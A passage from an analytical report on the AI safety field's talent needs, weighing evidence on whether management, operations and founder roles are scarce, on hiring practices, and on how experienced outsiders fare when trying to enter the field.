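There is much less evidence about research organizations. The World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs* describes current knowledge of how labs organize their work as largely anecdotal. The anecdotes suggest that many labs are badly managed, partly because the scientists who lead them have little management training. MATS could produce better evidence by randomly assigning research managers to some scholars and comparing the resulting research, although detecting a 10% gain would probably take several rounds of the programme.

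## What shows that management and operations posts are hard to fill?

Almost all the evidence comes from employers' accounts of their own hiring. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI safety organizations in two surveys had struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior manager of programmes or people. 80,000 Hours ran one survey, and a grantmaker it did not name ran the other. 80,000 Hours gave no figures for either survey and did not disclose the questions or the number of respondents.

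### What employers report

No results from the grantmaker's survey appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many organizations answered or whether they chose from a list of posts the grantmaker had drawn up.

The other survey is probably the one in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). Conor Barnes, not to be confused with METR founder Beth Barnes, manages 80,000 Hours' job board. Barnes and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked 38 people who run organizations in the field who they expected to hire, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find.

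Barnes listed four groups that employers had trouble finding: potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with AI context. Only the first group belongs to management and operations. The 2026 list from 80,000 Hours includes chief operating officers, directors of operations and programme managers, but Barnes's list does not. Either 80,000 Hours later used answers that Barnes had left out, or it was referring to a newer survey. Barnes gave no counts, so it is unclear how many of the 38 leaders mentioned chiefs of staff.

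Organizations that advertised for the same job title may have wanted different people. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advertised for several chiefs of staff, it explained that the title can mean anything from a very capable executive assistant to an independent leader.

In reporting the survey results, 80,000 Hours also describes these posts in one passage as the ones employers struggled most to fill and in another as the most important bottleneck to growth. Employers know from experience whether a post was hard to fill. To say that the vacancy limited growth, they have to judge what the organization would have done with someone in the post, and few people can do that reliably.

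Żurek reached a similar view in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* after collecting about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Operations roles seemed to be among the hardest to fill, and senior operators such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff were the scarcest. According to Żurek, employers want people with both experience and commitment to the organization's mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. Żurek also found that research managers were particularly hard to recruit.

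The finding about senior operators rests on unpublished data and five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. The interviews can explain why the work is difficult to enter, but they are too few to show how many posts are empty across the field. The evidence on leaders is even weaker. Żurek had heard of a few organizations that had searched for a leader for a long time, and called the wider shortage an intuition.

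### How many suitable people apply

The only figures that compare research posts with other posts come from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz, 2026), the announcement that Kairos and Constellation made in spring 2026. Topaz wrote that many organizations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post. A non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five meet the core requirements, which Topaz defined as strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence.

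Topaz had talked to about 30 senior leaders over the previous six months, more people than MATS interviewed. But the applicant counts come from the two organizations' own experience and from anecdotes in their networks. Topaz did not say how many vacancies the counts cover or how many of the leaders had reported anything similar.

Five suitable applicants are plenty for one vacancy, so the counts show a shortage only if several employers are competing for the same people. Suppose ten organizations each advertise for a programme manager and receive three suitable applications. All ten can hire if the applications came from thirty different people, but seven posts stay empty if the same three people applied everywhere. Research applications overlap too, since someone finishing a fellowship may apply to every group that is hiring. A post with no suitable applicants is hard to fill, but Topaz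 did not report how many posts had none.

One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Topaz's account instead implies plenty of interest but few suitable people. Both may be accurate for different employers, but a lack of interest calls for advertising, while a lack of suitable people calls for training or lower requirements.

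Kairos and Constellation also had something to gain from the claim. Topaz's post invited applications to the two organizations' new Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. Kairos later advertised ten posts, in areas such as events and support for university groups. It reported that it had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six, so it was evidently hiring some of the people it had called scarce. However, Kairos started the year with three staff, so it needed only a few recruits to double.

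BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for an online event, says two recent analyses both describe a contrast between posts with dozens of qualified applicants and posts with only a few. Its wording is close to Topaz's, so a reader could easily mistake one set of anecdotes for two separate findings.

Żurek's review is not fully independent of Topaz either. Topaz and Ryan Kidd of MATS both commented on a draft, and Żurek was training as a fieldbuilder on the Astra Fellowship. The Generator Residency has replaced that fellowship's fieldbuilding track. Żurek warns that much of the published material comes from a few people and organizations, particularly Kidd and MATS. The people who know most about hiring in such a small field are bound to know one another. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports.

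### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements show what employers were looking for, even if those employers never reported trouble hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. 80,000 Hours had tagged each posting with the main skills it required, sometimes more than one. Research appeared in 43% of postings, operations in 19% and management in 14%. The operations figure is somewhat too high because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to 15%.

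Of 349 leadership postings, with titles such as chief, head or director, 52% required management skills, 36% required operations skills and fewer than 9% required research skills. Żurek cautions that many leaders may still need some technical knowledge, since the postings' skill tags include only the most important skills.

Without the correction, 1,061 postings called for operations skills, management skills or both, and 1,571 called for research skills, a ratio of about two to three. Fellowships in 2026 were training roughly one person for other work for every seven researchers. This suggests that training is lopsided toward research, but it is weaker evidence about senior posts, because employers don't expect a fellowship to produce a chief operating officer.

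These figures don't measure how hard the posts were to fill. An employer may fill all fifty of the research posts it advertises but fail to fill its one operations post. The job board also misses part of the demand for experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that employers often tell the organization they want people with many years or decades of experience, but may not advertise those posts publicly.

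AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) uses a smaller sample of 69 open posts, taken on 17 June directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations rather than from the job board. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as chief of staff or director, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The published summary does not separate senior researchers from senior operators.

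A count made on one day also exaggerates the share of posts that take a long time to fill. If an organization opens one junior and one senior post every month, and fills junior posts in one month and senior posts in six, it will usually have one junior opening and six senior ones. The high proportion of senior titles in June may therefore mean that senior people are hard to find, or that employers created many senior posts.

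### Senior researchers or senior operators?

By contrast, MATS Research concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that technical organizations mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors. John Teichman of MATS conducted all the interviews, mostly with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

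Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions and did not publish counts. MATS trains researchers and, like Kairos, has a stake in which shortage people believe exists. A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on talent needs had held up and was told that MATS had not formally checked.

Teichman found rising demand for "amplifiers", people who support research, manage projects across organizations and help put technical work into practice. But at the time, technical employers strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an established line of research.

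Barnes and Teichman seem to disagree partly because they asked different questions. Barnes asked which qualities were hardest to find in applicants, while Teichman wanted to learn what organizations needed and what held back their hiring. Both answers could be true of the same research group if its hardest post to fill is chief operating officer but its head of research has no time to supervise anyone else.

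The organizations differed as well. Teichman spoke mainly to people doing technical work. A nonprofit that runs fellowships and conferences employs few scientists, so the posts it struggles most to fill are likely to be in management or operations. In Teichman's smaller number of interviews about governance, the main gap was people who had both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Barnes's list also includes people with policy experience.

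The word "manager" is also ambiguous. Żurek summarizes the problem Teichman found as a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, for example as research managers. At MATS, however, judging the science is the mentor's job, not the research manager's. Teichman's interviews are therefore evidence that scientific supervisors are scarce, but not that research managers are.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the broader explanation that employers were short of experienced people in several kinds of work besides operations. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. BlueDot's examples are engineers, research leads, communications leads and policy leads.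 None are operations staff, but BlueDot calls the examples illustrative, so the omission may mean little.

This is to be expected in such a young field. By McAleese's estimates, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so about two thirds of its people, possibly more, had joined within three years. Some brought experience from elsewhere, but few can have worked in AI safety for five years in any job. Employers who report that senior operators are scarce may be describing a general shortage of senior people.

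To show that organizers are scarcer than researchers, someone would need to ask the same employers about posts of equal seniority. Topaz's applicant counts come closest, but they compare all research posts with all non-research posts. If most of the research openings were junior and many of the others were senior, the difference in applicant counts would partly reflect seniority.

For technical research groups, Teichman's account is more convincing because it explains how the shortage limits hiring. Groups with little supervision to spare hire only people who need little help. Nobody has published a similar interview-based explanation of how an empty operations post stopped a technical group from hiring researchers. For organizations that run programmes, the reports from 80,000 Hours and Topaz deserve more weight. Even there, experience varies. In a study based on eight interviews, the leader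 of a small research organization said a referral had solved its latest operations problem.

The forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* is about strong candidates who could not find jobs. In a February 2026 reply, Conor Barnes offered another explanation, that the field may need more people even though its organizations lack the management capacity to absorb them. This could mean a shortage of scientific supervisors, other managers, or both.

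### The operations shortage of 2018

Similar claims date back to at least March 2018, when Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours called operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism in an article title still listed on the EA Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety organizations have ties to it. Most of the 12 operations specialists who advised on the article had worked at groups concerned with risks from AI, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

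The article relied mainly on a 2017 survey in which leaders in effective altruism rated the skills most needed at their own organization and in the movement as a whole. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, still includes the scores, some of which are below.

| Skill | Own organization | Effective altruism as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement and wide knowledge | 20 | 21 |
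| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 |
| Management | 15 | 18 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 6 |
| Machine learning and technical AI expertise | 9 | 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 |

At the leaders' own organizations, operations scored 10, the same as mathematics and statistics and half as much as generalist research. Adding the score for administrators makes it equal to generalist research, so the article's title was defensible, but the survey gave stronger evidence of a shortage of managers. Leaders also rated both management and operations as greater needs for the movement than for their own organizations. They know their own vacancies first-hand, but may have picked up their view of the movement from one another.

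The survey also asked leaders how much in donations their recent hires were worth over three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one, but there was no separate figure for operations staff. 80,000 Hours therefore asked two people who hired operations staff. One valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million.

Low pay explains part of the difficulty, at least at university groups. If an operator is worth millions to an organization, it should be willing to pay more to hire one. 80,000 Hours agreed that salaries ought to rise, but pointed out that universities set the pay at some of these organizations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told 80,000 Hours that project managers with the same skills could earn more in business.

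Soon afterwards, in June 2018, 80,000 Hours devoted part of a podcast episode, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, to what the article had got wrong. The guest was Tara Mac Aulay, one of the 12 people who had advised on the article.

Effective Altruism Norway planned a camp for recruiting operations staff and won a grant for it in March 2019. Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019) write in *An update on Operations Camp 2019* that both 80,000 Hours and operations staff had told them that January that hiring was still a significant problem. Before running the camp, they did nine interviews at eight organizations and identified twelve challenges. They then asked 14 operations staff at a workshop to vote on the most pressing ones, and collected four more responses online. Documenting routines and keeping good staff ranked highest. Hiring was not among the top five, so they dropped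 the camp. Evjen and Ljønes repeated in their final report that recruitment was not one of the main bottlenecks.

The vote does not prove that the 2018 article was wrong. The voters already had operations jobs, and a director with an empty post might have ranked hiring higher. Chung and colleagues also wrote that recruitment was not much less important than they had thought, but they had found other problems that seemed more urgent.

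In 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note to the article saying that the shortage had eased. More people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and several hiring rounds had succeeded. There were fewer vacancies and more competition for them. By early 2022, 80,000 Hours thought the shortage might have worsened again, and it now writes that increased funding in 2021 and 2022 raised the need for operations staff.

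Employers disagreed in early 2022 about whether operations staff were scarce. One person who had hired for organizations with no fixed office said they had never seemed scarce. Hiring rounds in 2018 had brought in two or three highly skilled candidates, and later rounds at a different organization had brought in about ten. A recruiter at a large funder could easily name more than ten organizations or projects that were struggling to hire. The first employer suspected that the hard-to-fill jobs were in expensive cities such as San Francisco and London, where the pay for operations work was unattractive.

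The episode suggests that an operations shortage can ease within about two years and return when more money arrives. Announcing a shortage may help end it by persuading people to apply. But nobody measured the shortage in 2018, 2020 or 2022, so the evidence that it eased is no better than the evidence that it existed.

Publicity is also less likely to help now than it was in 2018, when few people in the movement were considering operations careers and an article could change that. According to Topaz, hundreds of people already apply for these posts, and more applications would mostly lead to more rejections. Experienced operators take years to train, so a shortage of them should last longer than a shortage of junior staff.

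### What employers could publish

No source gives both the salary offered and the time taken to fill the post for any group of management or operations vacancies. Without this information, readers cannot tell from a survey whether suitable people are scarce or the salary is too low. Suppose that two organizations are each looking for a head of operations. The first offers $120,000, finds two suitable people and loses both to better-paid jobs. The second offers $200,000 and also loses its two preferred candidates, because other AI safety groups have matched the offer. Both organizations would report that the post was hard to fill, but the first could probably solve the problem by raising the salary.

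Employers already have the records that would show whether management and operations posts are hard to fill. For each vacancy, they could publish the opening and closing dates, the salary, and the numbers of suitable applicants and refused offers. The same figures for senior research posts would show whether managers and operations staff are harder to find than other experienced staff. Coefficient Giving gave a small example in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, disclosing that it had extended a deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. That round was for grantmakers, and similar details about managers are very hard to find.

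Better surveys would also help. They could start from a list of organizations such as McAleese's and report how many did not reply, so that groups with no hiring problems are not left out. They could ask about every post an organization tried to fill in the past year, including those that were easy to fill. Reporting counts matters because the samples are small. If 12 of 38 leaders named chiefs of staff, that would be 32%, but even with a random sample the true share could plausibly be between about a fifth and nearly half.

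Anyone could repeat the June snapshot every week, without employers' cooperation, to see how long each advertisement stays up. This would miss jobs that organizations fill through personal contacts, and it would not show whether a post was filled or abandoned. Funders could ask grantees for this missing information in the reports they already receive, and the unnamed grantmaker could start by publishing its survey.

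## Why do hundreds of applicants produce so few hires?

One AI safety organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study from the summer of 2026. Several interviewees were puzzled that posts could attract so many applications and still stay open for months. People who can do these jobs may be rare, in which case the field needs to train more of them or attract them from elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that employers screen out people who could do the work. Better selection would then fill the posts sooner and at much lower cost.

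An employer cannot easily tell which of these is happening. Suppose that 20 of the 670 applicants could do the job, and that a quick look at the CVs lets through 70% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. Then 14 suitable and 65 unsuitable people reach the next stage. The employer finds that most of the 79 are unsuitable, and never learns that it rejected six suitable people. Employers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and five minutes on a CV, so reading 670 of them takes between 6 and 56 hours.

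CVs have also become less informative. One recruiter described applicants who could not talk about the experience on their own CVs. Another organization found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled. This supports both explanations, since some strong-looking applicants can't do the job and some weak-looking ones can. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, far more than the handful of suitable applicants Topaz reported.

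### What employers told two outsiders

In spring 2026, two experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety published an earlier interview study of employers in the field. One had built operations departments at architecture and IT firms, and the other had led technology teams. They approached about 20 organizations, and twelve responded. The study used seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most of these accounts came from field-building and governance groups, which limits what the study can show about technical research groups. The interviewers acknowledged that their own difficulties made them likely to find a problem, and that they had started with the idea of creating a fellowship to solve it.

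Their clearest finding was that personal connections were the most common route to a hire. Four accounts stated this directly, and all but one of the others implied it. The employer might already know the person, meet them at a conference or get a recommendation from a departing employee. Open hiring rounds often produced few applications or candidates who did not know the field. Other employers report hundreds of applications, so the numbers probably vary a good deal between organizations.

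Referrals seem to matter most for senior posts. The fieldbuilder gergo guessed in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025) that 30–50% of paid posts in the movement are filled outside ordinary open rounds. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that over 80% of senior hires are made without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, counts of applications describe only a small part of senior hiring. These counts may also make candidates look scarcer than they are, because well-connected people take jobs that are never advertised, and employers then advertise the posts their contacts could not fill.

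Employers have good reasons to rely on referrals. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and gergo adds that organizations are anxious to avoid firing anyone, partly because funders may see it as a sign of poor management. Technical employers, who had little time to supervise, told MATS Research that they relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. But referrals only reach people someone in the field already knows.

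The employers in the eight accounts disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to the organization's mission first, because they could teach the field later. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries must already care about its purpose. The same applicant could therefore impress one employer and fail an early round at another. The interviewers also suspected that some managers mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment, since a newcomer may care deeply about the risks of AI without knowing the usual vocabulary.

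Employers came closest to agreeing on work tests, which were their main way of choosing operations staff, whatever else they valued. A good test lets an unknown applicant show skill directly. But the interviewers in the follow-up study heard of a test that focused on different skills from those the job description emphasised.

Hiring from inside the field had drawbacks. At one organization, people without an operations background ran operations, and they needed correction and extra training. Elsewhere, researchers who had become managers out of a sense of duty were learning to manage from courses and AI tools. Another organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The new employee learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organization much more efficient. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how outsiders perform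 on average, but the organization would have missed a good hire if it had required AI safety experience.

The small research organization mentioned earlier had solved its latest operations problem through a referral, and its leader did not count finding operations staff among its main challenges. The interviewers suggested that organizations with good networks may not notice a wider shortage. That is possible, but an organization that only occasionally needs operations staff may simply have enough contacts. One that plans to double its staff within a year would run out of contacts much sooner.

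### How long does it take to learn the field?

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior managers and operators to have context. Two of them, described earlier, are that these staff need to stand in for an organization's leaders and that organizations lack the time to teach them. The third is that people do better work, and enjoy it more, in a group whose purpose they share. This third reason supports hiring for mission alignment rather than context, since a person can share a group's purpose before learning much about the field. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could clearly represent the leaders on strategy.

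Several people in the eight accounts thought this was the wrong way round. They said that for most roles, a capable senior professional can gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. Someone who does similar work at a think tank covering dozens of issues made the same argument in a comment on the announcement by Kairos and Constellation, and thought two or three weeks would be enough.

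One of the people behind the announcement replied that a programme manager in a small organization makes important strategic decisions almost every week, and that people without a good understanding of the field tend to get these wrong. The reply added that newcomers to AI safety start with worse misconceptions about its priorities than newcomers to other fields. In this person's experience, they can take months to learn enough, and often never do. A former head of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand also doubted that a few weeks are enough, suspecting that people who think so have low standards. Both sides relied on personal experience, and neither offered records of how long new employees had taken to learn enough.

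Part of the disagreement comes from the word "context", which covers several kinds of knowledge. gergo's list includes technical concepts, books, the history of effective altruism, and what each organization is trying to achieve. A newcomer could probably learn the main concepts in a few weeks. It likely takes longer to learn which researchers make good mentors, or which projects a funder would consider worthwhile, because people seldom write this down. The interviewers heard about a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made its decisions, so one person had to trace its history through a chain of former staff. Better records would have made that job easier for an outsider without lowering any standards.

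How much context a person needs also depends on the post. gergo thinks it matters less in operations than in field-building, senior management or raising money from the field's own funders. According to BlueDot Impact, FAR.AI's head of people operations, Yordanos Asmare, had spent more than a decade working on talent and operations in venture capital, start-ups and NGOs. Employers in the eight accounts disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without knowledge close to the research, and another thought seniority mattered more.

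Mission alignment is probably harder to teach. David Kristoffersson hires for a small AI safety and governance group and has tried to recruit more widely. In a comment on gergo's post, he wrote that applicants need to take seriously both the risks and the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon, but don't need to know the field's people, events or jargon. An employer can find out in a conversation whether an applicant takes these concerns seriously.

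gergo expects employers filling some senior posts to choose a less experienced person with plenty of context over an older one with whom they might have to argue about which risks matter most. Such arguments can waste time, but an experienced manager may also be right. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, said that ageism was common in effective altruism. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and works for Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into AI risk, had found people receptive.

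Whether to train an outsider also depends on how long the post would otherwise stay empty. Suppose an employer needs eight months to find an insider, while an outsider could start in two months and would be half as productive for the first four. By the end of the eighth month, the outsider has done the equivalent of four months' work and the insider has done none. If training takes five hours of the director's time each week for those first four months, the total is about 85 hours. Hiring an outsider looks much worse if outsiders often fail, because the employer then loses the training time and has to start the search again.

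### Organizers from other movements

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek wrote that almost no pools of people outside the AI safety community had field-building experience. Commenters found this hard to believe. One pointed out that the environmental movement has done such work for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded 130 years ago, has chapters in every state and about four million members. The commenter also named the labour, religious, civil rights and voter registration movements, and estimated that tens of thousands of people work as organizers in them.

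Żurek replied that such people certainly exist, but that employers have no obvious group to approach and can't easily search for them online because their job titles rarely mention field-building. If people with relevant experience exist but employers don't know where to look, a recruiter with contacts in those movements might help more than another training programme. Their skills might not all transfer, since persuading thousands of people to join a campaign is different from choosing twenty promising researchers. But someone who has run local chapters, trained volunteers and managed staff has much of the experience that AI safety employers say is missing.

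Employers may also misjudge experience from other fields. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented on *New talent is coming to AI safety* that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health staff often have to act quickly on new problems with incomplete information and few resources. Hiring managers who have only worked in AI safety may not know this.

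### Seven programmes for everyone else

Far more people train for research than for any other work in AI safety. Topaz counted about 20 research fellowships but only seven programmes for other kinds of work, none of them mainly for operations staff or managers:

| Programme | Trains people for |
|---|---|
| Tarbell | Journalism about AI |
| Catalyze Impact | Founding AI safety organizations |
| Seldon Lab | Founding companies that make society more resilient to AI |
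| Horizon | American policy and politics |
| Talos | European policy and politics |
| Frame | Communications |
| Pathfinder | Organizing university AI safety groups |

Even Pathfinder produces few organizers, since most of its fellows still intend to become researchers. Topaz estimated that Pathfinder and a few places on the Astra Fellowship led to only five to ten field-building hires a year. The Generator Residency was designed to add places for this kind of work.

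Training about seven researchers for every person trained for other work roughly matches the current workforce, which Topaz describes as a few thousand people in research and a few hundred in other roles. But the job board postings discussed earlier suggest that employers now advertise a different mix of jobs.

Fellowships also give newcomers a way to prove themselves. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, then a technical one, and then spend several months working with a mentor who can recommend them. Even without a fellowship, they can publish a good research idea. People who want to show that they can run an organization usually need to be given one to run. According to Topaz, employers won't give important operational posts to untested junior people, who then have nowhere to be tested. One of the two interviewers found only six suitable programmes for people outside research,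 applied to four and got into one.

Experienced managers face a similar difficulty. 80,000 Hours says that recruiters want evidence of good strategic decisions in AI safety, but people outside the field have few ways to provide it. Managers and operations staff cannot easily point to something like a research paper. They may have prevented a budget crisis or persuaded two teams to work together, but recruiters will find it hard to judge from a CV how well they did it.

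80,000 Hours therefore suggests that applicants write about AI safety, because several hiring managers said this makes people easier to advance. The advice makes more sense for a policy or communications post than for many operations jobs. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, wrote in June 2026 that candidates should instead demonstrate success in the work they wanted to do. West admitted that this can be particularly hard in generalist roles. A short paid contract would often provide better evidence than an essay. An employer could hire someone for three weeks to redesign its recruitment process, then decide whether to offer more work.

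Status and pay also discourage people from choosing these careers. Research brings more recognition than operations, and a good operator's contribution may be invisible outside the organization. In most companies and political parties, people compete for senior posts because those posts bring more money, visibility and influence. Żurek argues that leading an AI safety organization is often no better rewarded than research, so the extra risk and responsibility may put people off. Most university group organizers study computer science or a related subject, so they can move into research instead.

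Hundreds of people apply despite the low pay and status, but these conditions probably affect who applies. A recent graduate may see an operations post as a good way into the field, while someone who runs a department elsewhere would have to take a pay cut and perhaps a less senior role. 80,000 Hours says that many organizations have responded by promoting junior employees, who already understand the organization's thinking, instead of hiring experienced people from outside. This fills some posts, but the new managers have to gain professional experience on the job.

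### What experienced applicants went through

For the follow-up study, the two interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had made a serious effort to enter AI safety, and to seven people who lead organizations or match candidates with jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, technology, government and healthcare. Most had come forward after reading the first study, so people who had found the process frustrating were probably more likely to take part.

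One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know what they had submitted. Seven of the 18 candidates eventually could no longer justify continuing. Three received a career-change grant or a paid fellowship, and five were focusing on their own projects.

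Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience, began trying to move into work on existential risk in 2023. By his count in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, he had put about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, into courses, conferences, meetings with around 140 people, and 21 applications by the end of 2024.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of treating paid web design as a side project. As a volunteer, Marais researched users' needs and redesigned an events page for one AI safety group, and rebuilt another group's website. People at a conference said these skills were needed, and some leads looked promising, but by June none had become a paid contract. A commenter argued that if employers were desperate for generalists, they would not expect months of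 unpaid work first. Another worried that the field was selecting people who could afford long uncertainty instead of those who had the most to contribute.

These accounts show that entering the field can be slow and expensive, but not that the applicants would have done well in the jobs they wanted. The experience of Cameron Holmes, the MATS research manager described earlier, is stronger evidence that employers miss good people. Holmes applied to ten openings without getting an interview, then joined MATS and later became a senior research manager. This case is still ambiguous, because Holmes completed an AI safety course and a technical project during the transition, and the earlier openings may have required different skills.

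### Rare candidates or choosy employers?

In the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Conor Barnes said that applicants with excellent credentials often lack context. Nicolae, the author, replied that any employer with 300 good applicants will pick the one who can start with the least supervision, which is ordinary competition for jobs and hardly a sign of a shortage. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired people who were not yet a perfect fit and trained them.

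AI safety organizations can take fewer risks in hiring because they are small. A bad hire does little harm to a company with 50,000 employees, but in a nonprofit of twelve, one person is more than 8% of the staff. Small organizations may therefore be right to reject people who would probably have done well. But when many organizations do this, the field can end up with unfilled jobs and many capable people outside it.

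The view that employers are too selective is fairly convincing for clearly defined work such as finance, payroll and recruitment systems. Many people do this work in other sectors, and 80,000 Hours and gergo accept that it requires less context. Suitable candidates are more likely to be rare for jobs such as chief operating officer at a small research group, which may require years of management experience and good judgement about AI safety strategy. Few people have had time to acquire both in such a young field, although employers add to the scarcity by hiring only those who already have them.

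The best test of this would compare how insiders and outsiders perform once hired. Supervisors from several organizations could rate managers and operators after a year, ideally using the same questions. If the outsiders who narrowly got their jobs did better than the insiders who narrowly got theirs, employers would seem to be demanding too much of outsiders. Comparing the average outsider with the average insider could mislead, since the few outsiders who are hired may be exceptional and a poor guide to how the next-best outsider would perform.

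Employers could also invite a random sample of the people they rejected based on their CVs to take a paid work test, and grade it without knowing who took it. If an employer had rejected 600 applicants, tested 50 of them and found that none passed, up to about 6% of the 600, or 36 people, might still have been able to pass. Testing 150 without finding anyone would lower that limit to about 2%, or 12 people. If several passed, and the test measured skills the job needed, the employer would know that it had been rejecting the kind of people it said it could not find.

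## Does the field have too few founders?

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn made the case for starting new organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and was partway through a hiring round. Far more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could employ, and he thought they alone would probably have been enough to start a handful of new organizations.

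### The case for more organizations in 2023

Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn based both on impressions of the people employers and training programmes were turning away. A few of them might do research alone on a small grant, but Hobbhahn expected almost nobody with a family or an established career to take that risk.

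Hobbhahn also compared the field with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. Only 100 to 500 people worked full-time on making AI systems do what people intend. If that problem is as hard as either project, the field needs roughly a thousand times as many people. Hobbhahn wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, because powerful AI might arrive by 2033 or earlier. He thought a handful of existing groups could manage tenfold growth in about four years, but that the faster pace would probably require new groups.

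Even four years was optimistic, because tenfold growth in that time means 78% a year, and McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Much of that growth came from new organizations. One reader of Hobbhahn's post had also expected existing groups to expand, and asked people who worked at them why this hadn't happened. The reader concluded that larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that one project can damage the reputation of the others.

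Hobbhahn thinks little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups closed, because most of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety and could take their new skills to another group. This argument is convincing for junior staff, but a senior researcher who spends two years on a failed organization could have supervised several people elsewhere.

Hobbhahn thought a new group could start without good research plans or experienced mentors. It could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work, and its members would learn to lead by doing it. Operations were also less of an obstacle than Hobbhahn had feared before starting Apollo, because many good operations people wanted to enter the field and outside organizations could help with administration. This is surprising given later reports of a shortage of operations staff, but a founder with an interesting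 new project may find it easier to recruit than an established group does.

### What the funders replied

Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that the funder wanted to spend more and would be glad to fund some new organizations. But she added that people who tried to start one after reading Hobbhahn's post might not find it easy to raise money. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had no team. Requests to start an organization took especially long to assess because Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on them. It also held them to a higher standard than requests from the same person for money to study or change careers, because new organizations often ran into complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced.

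A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on extreme risks, said that even if the fund doubled the money it raised, it would probably support more independent researchers and existing grantees before funding most new organizations.

Several readers volunteered in comments to start or continue research groups. One had led a data science team, then spent a year and a half working alone on AI safety research while many employers turned them down. This person later found a good position through the discussion. Another wanted to open an interpretability lab and had applied to a few incubators and investors without success. Members of a small group formed during MATS were looking for funding to continue. Nobody can tell from the comments whether these people would have made good founders, but a lack of willing founders was evidently not the only obstacle at the time.

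Hobbhahn asked funders to offer groups of up to five people a standard starting package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. By 2026 Coefficient's Project Tailwind was offering at least that much, and EA Funds had opened its fund for early-stage projects. Funders' reluctance therefore explains less of any shortage today than it did in 2023.

### Kidd's argument of 2025

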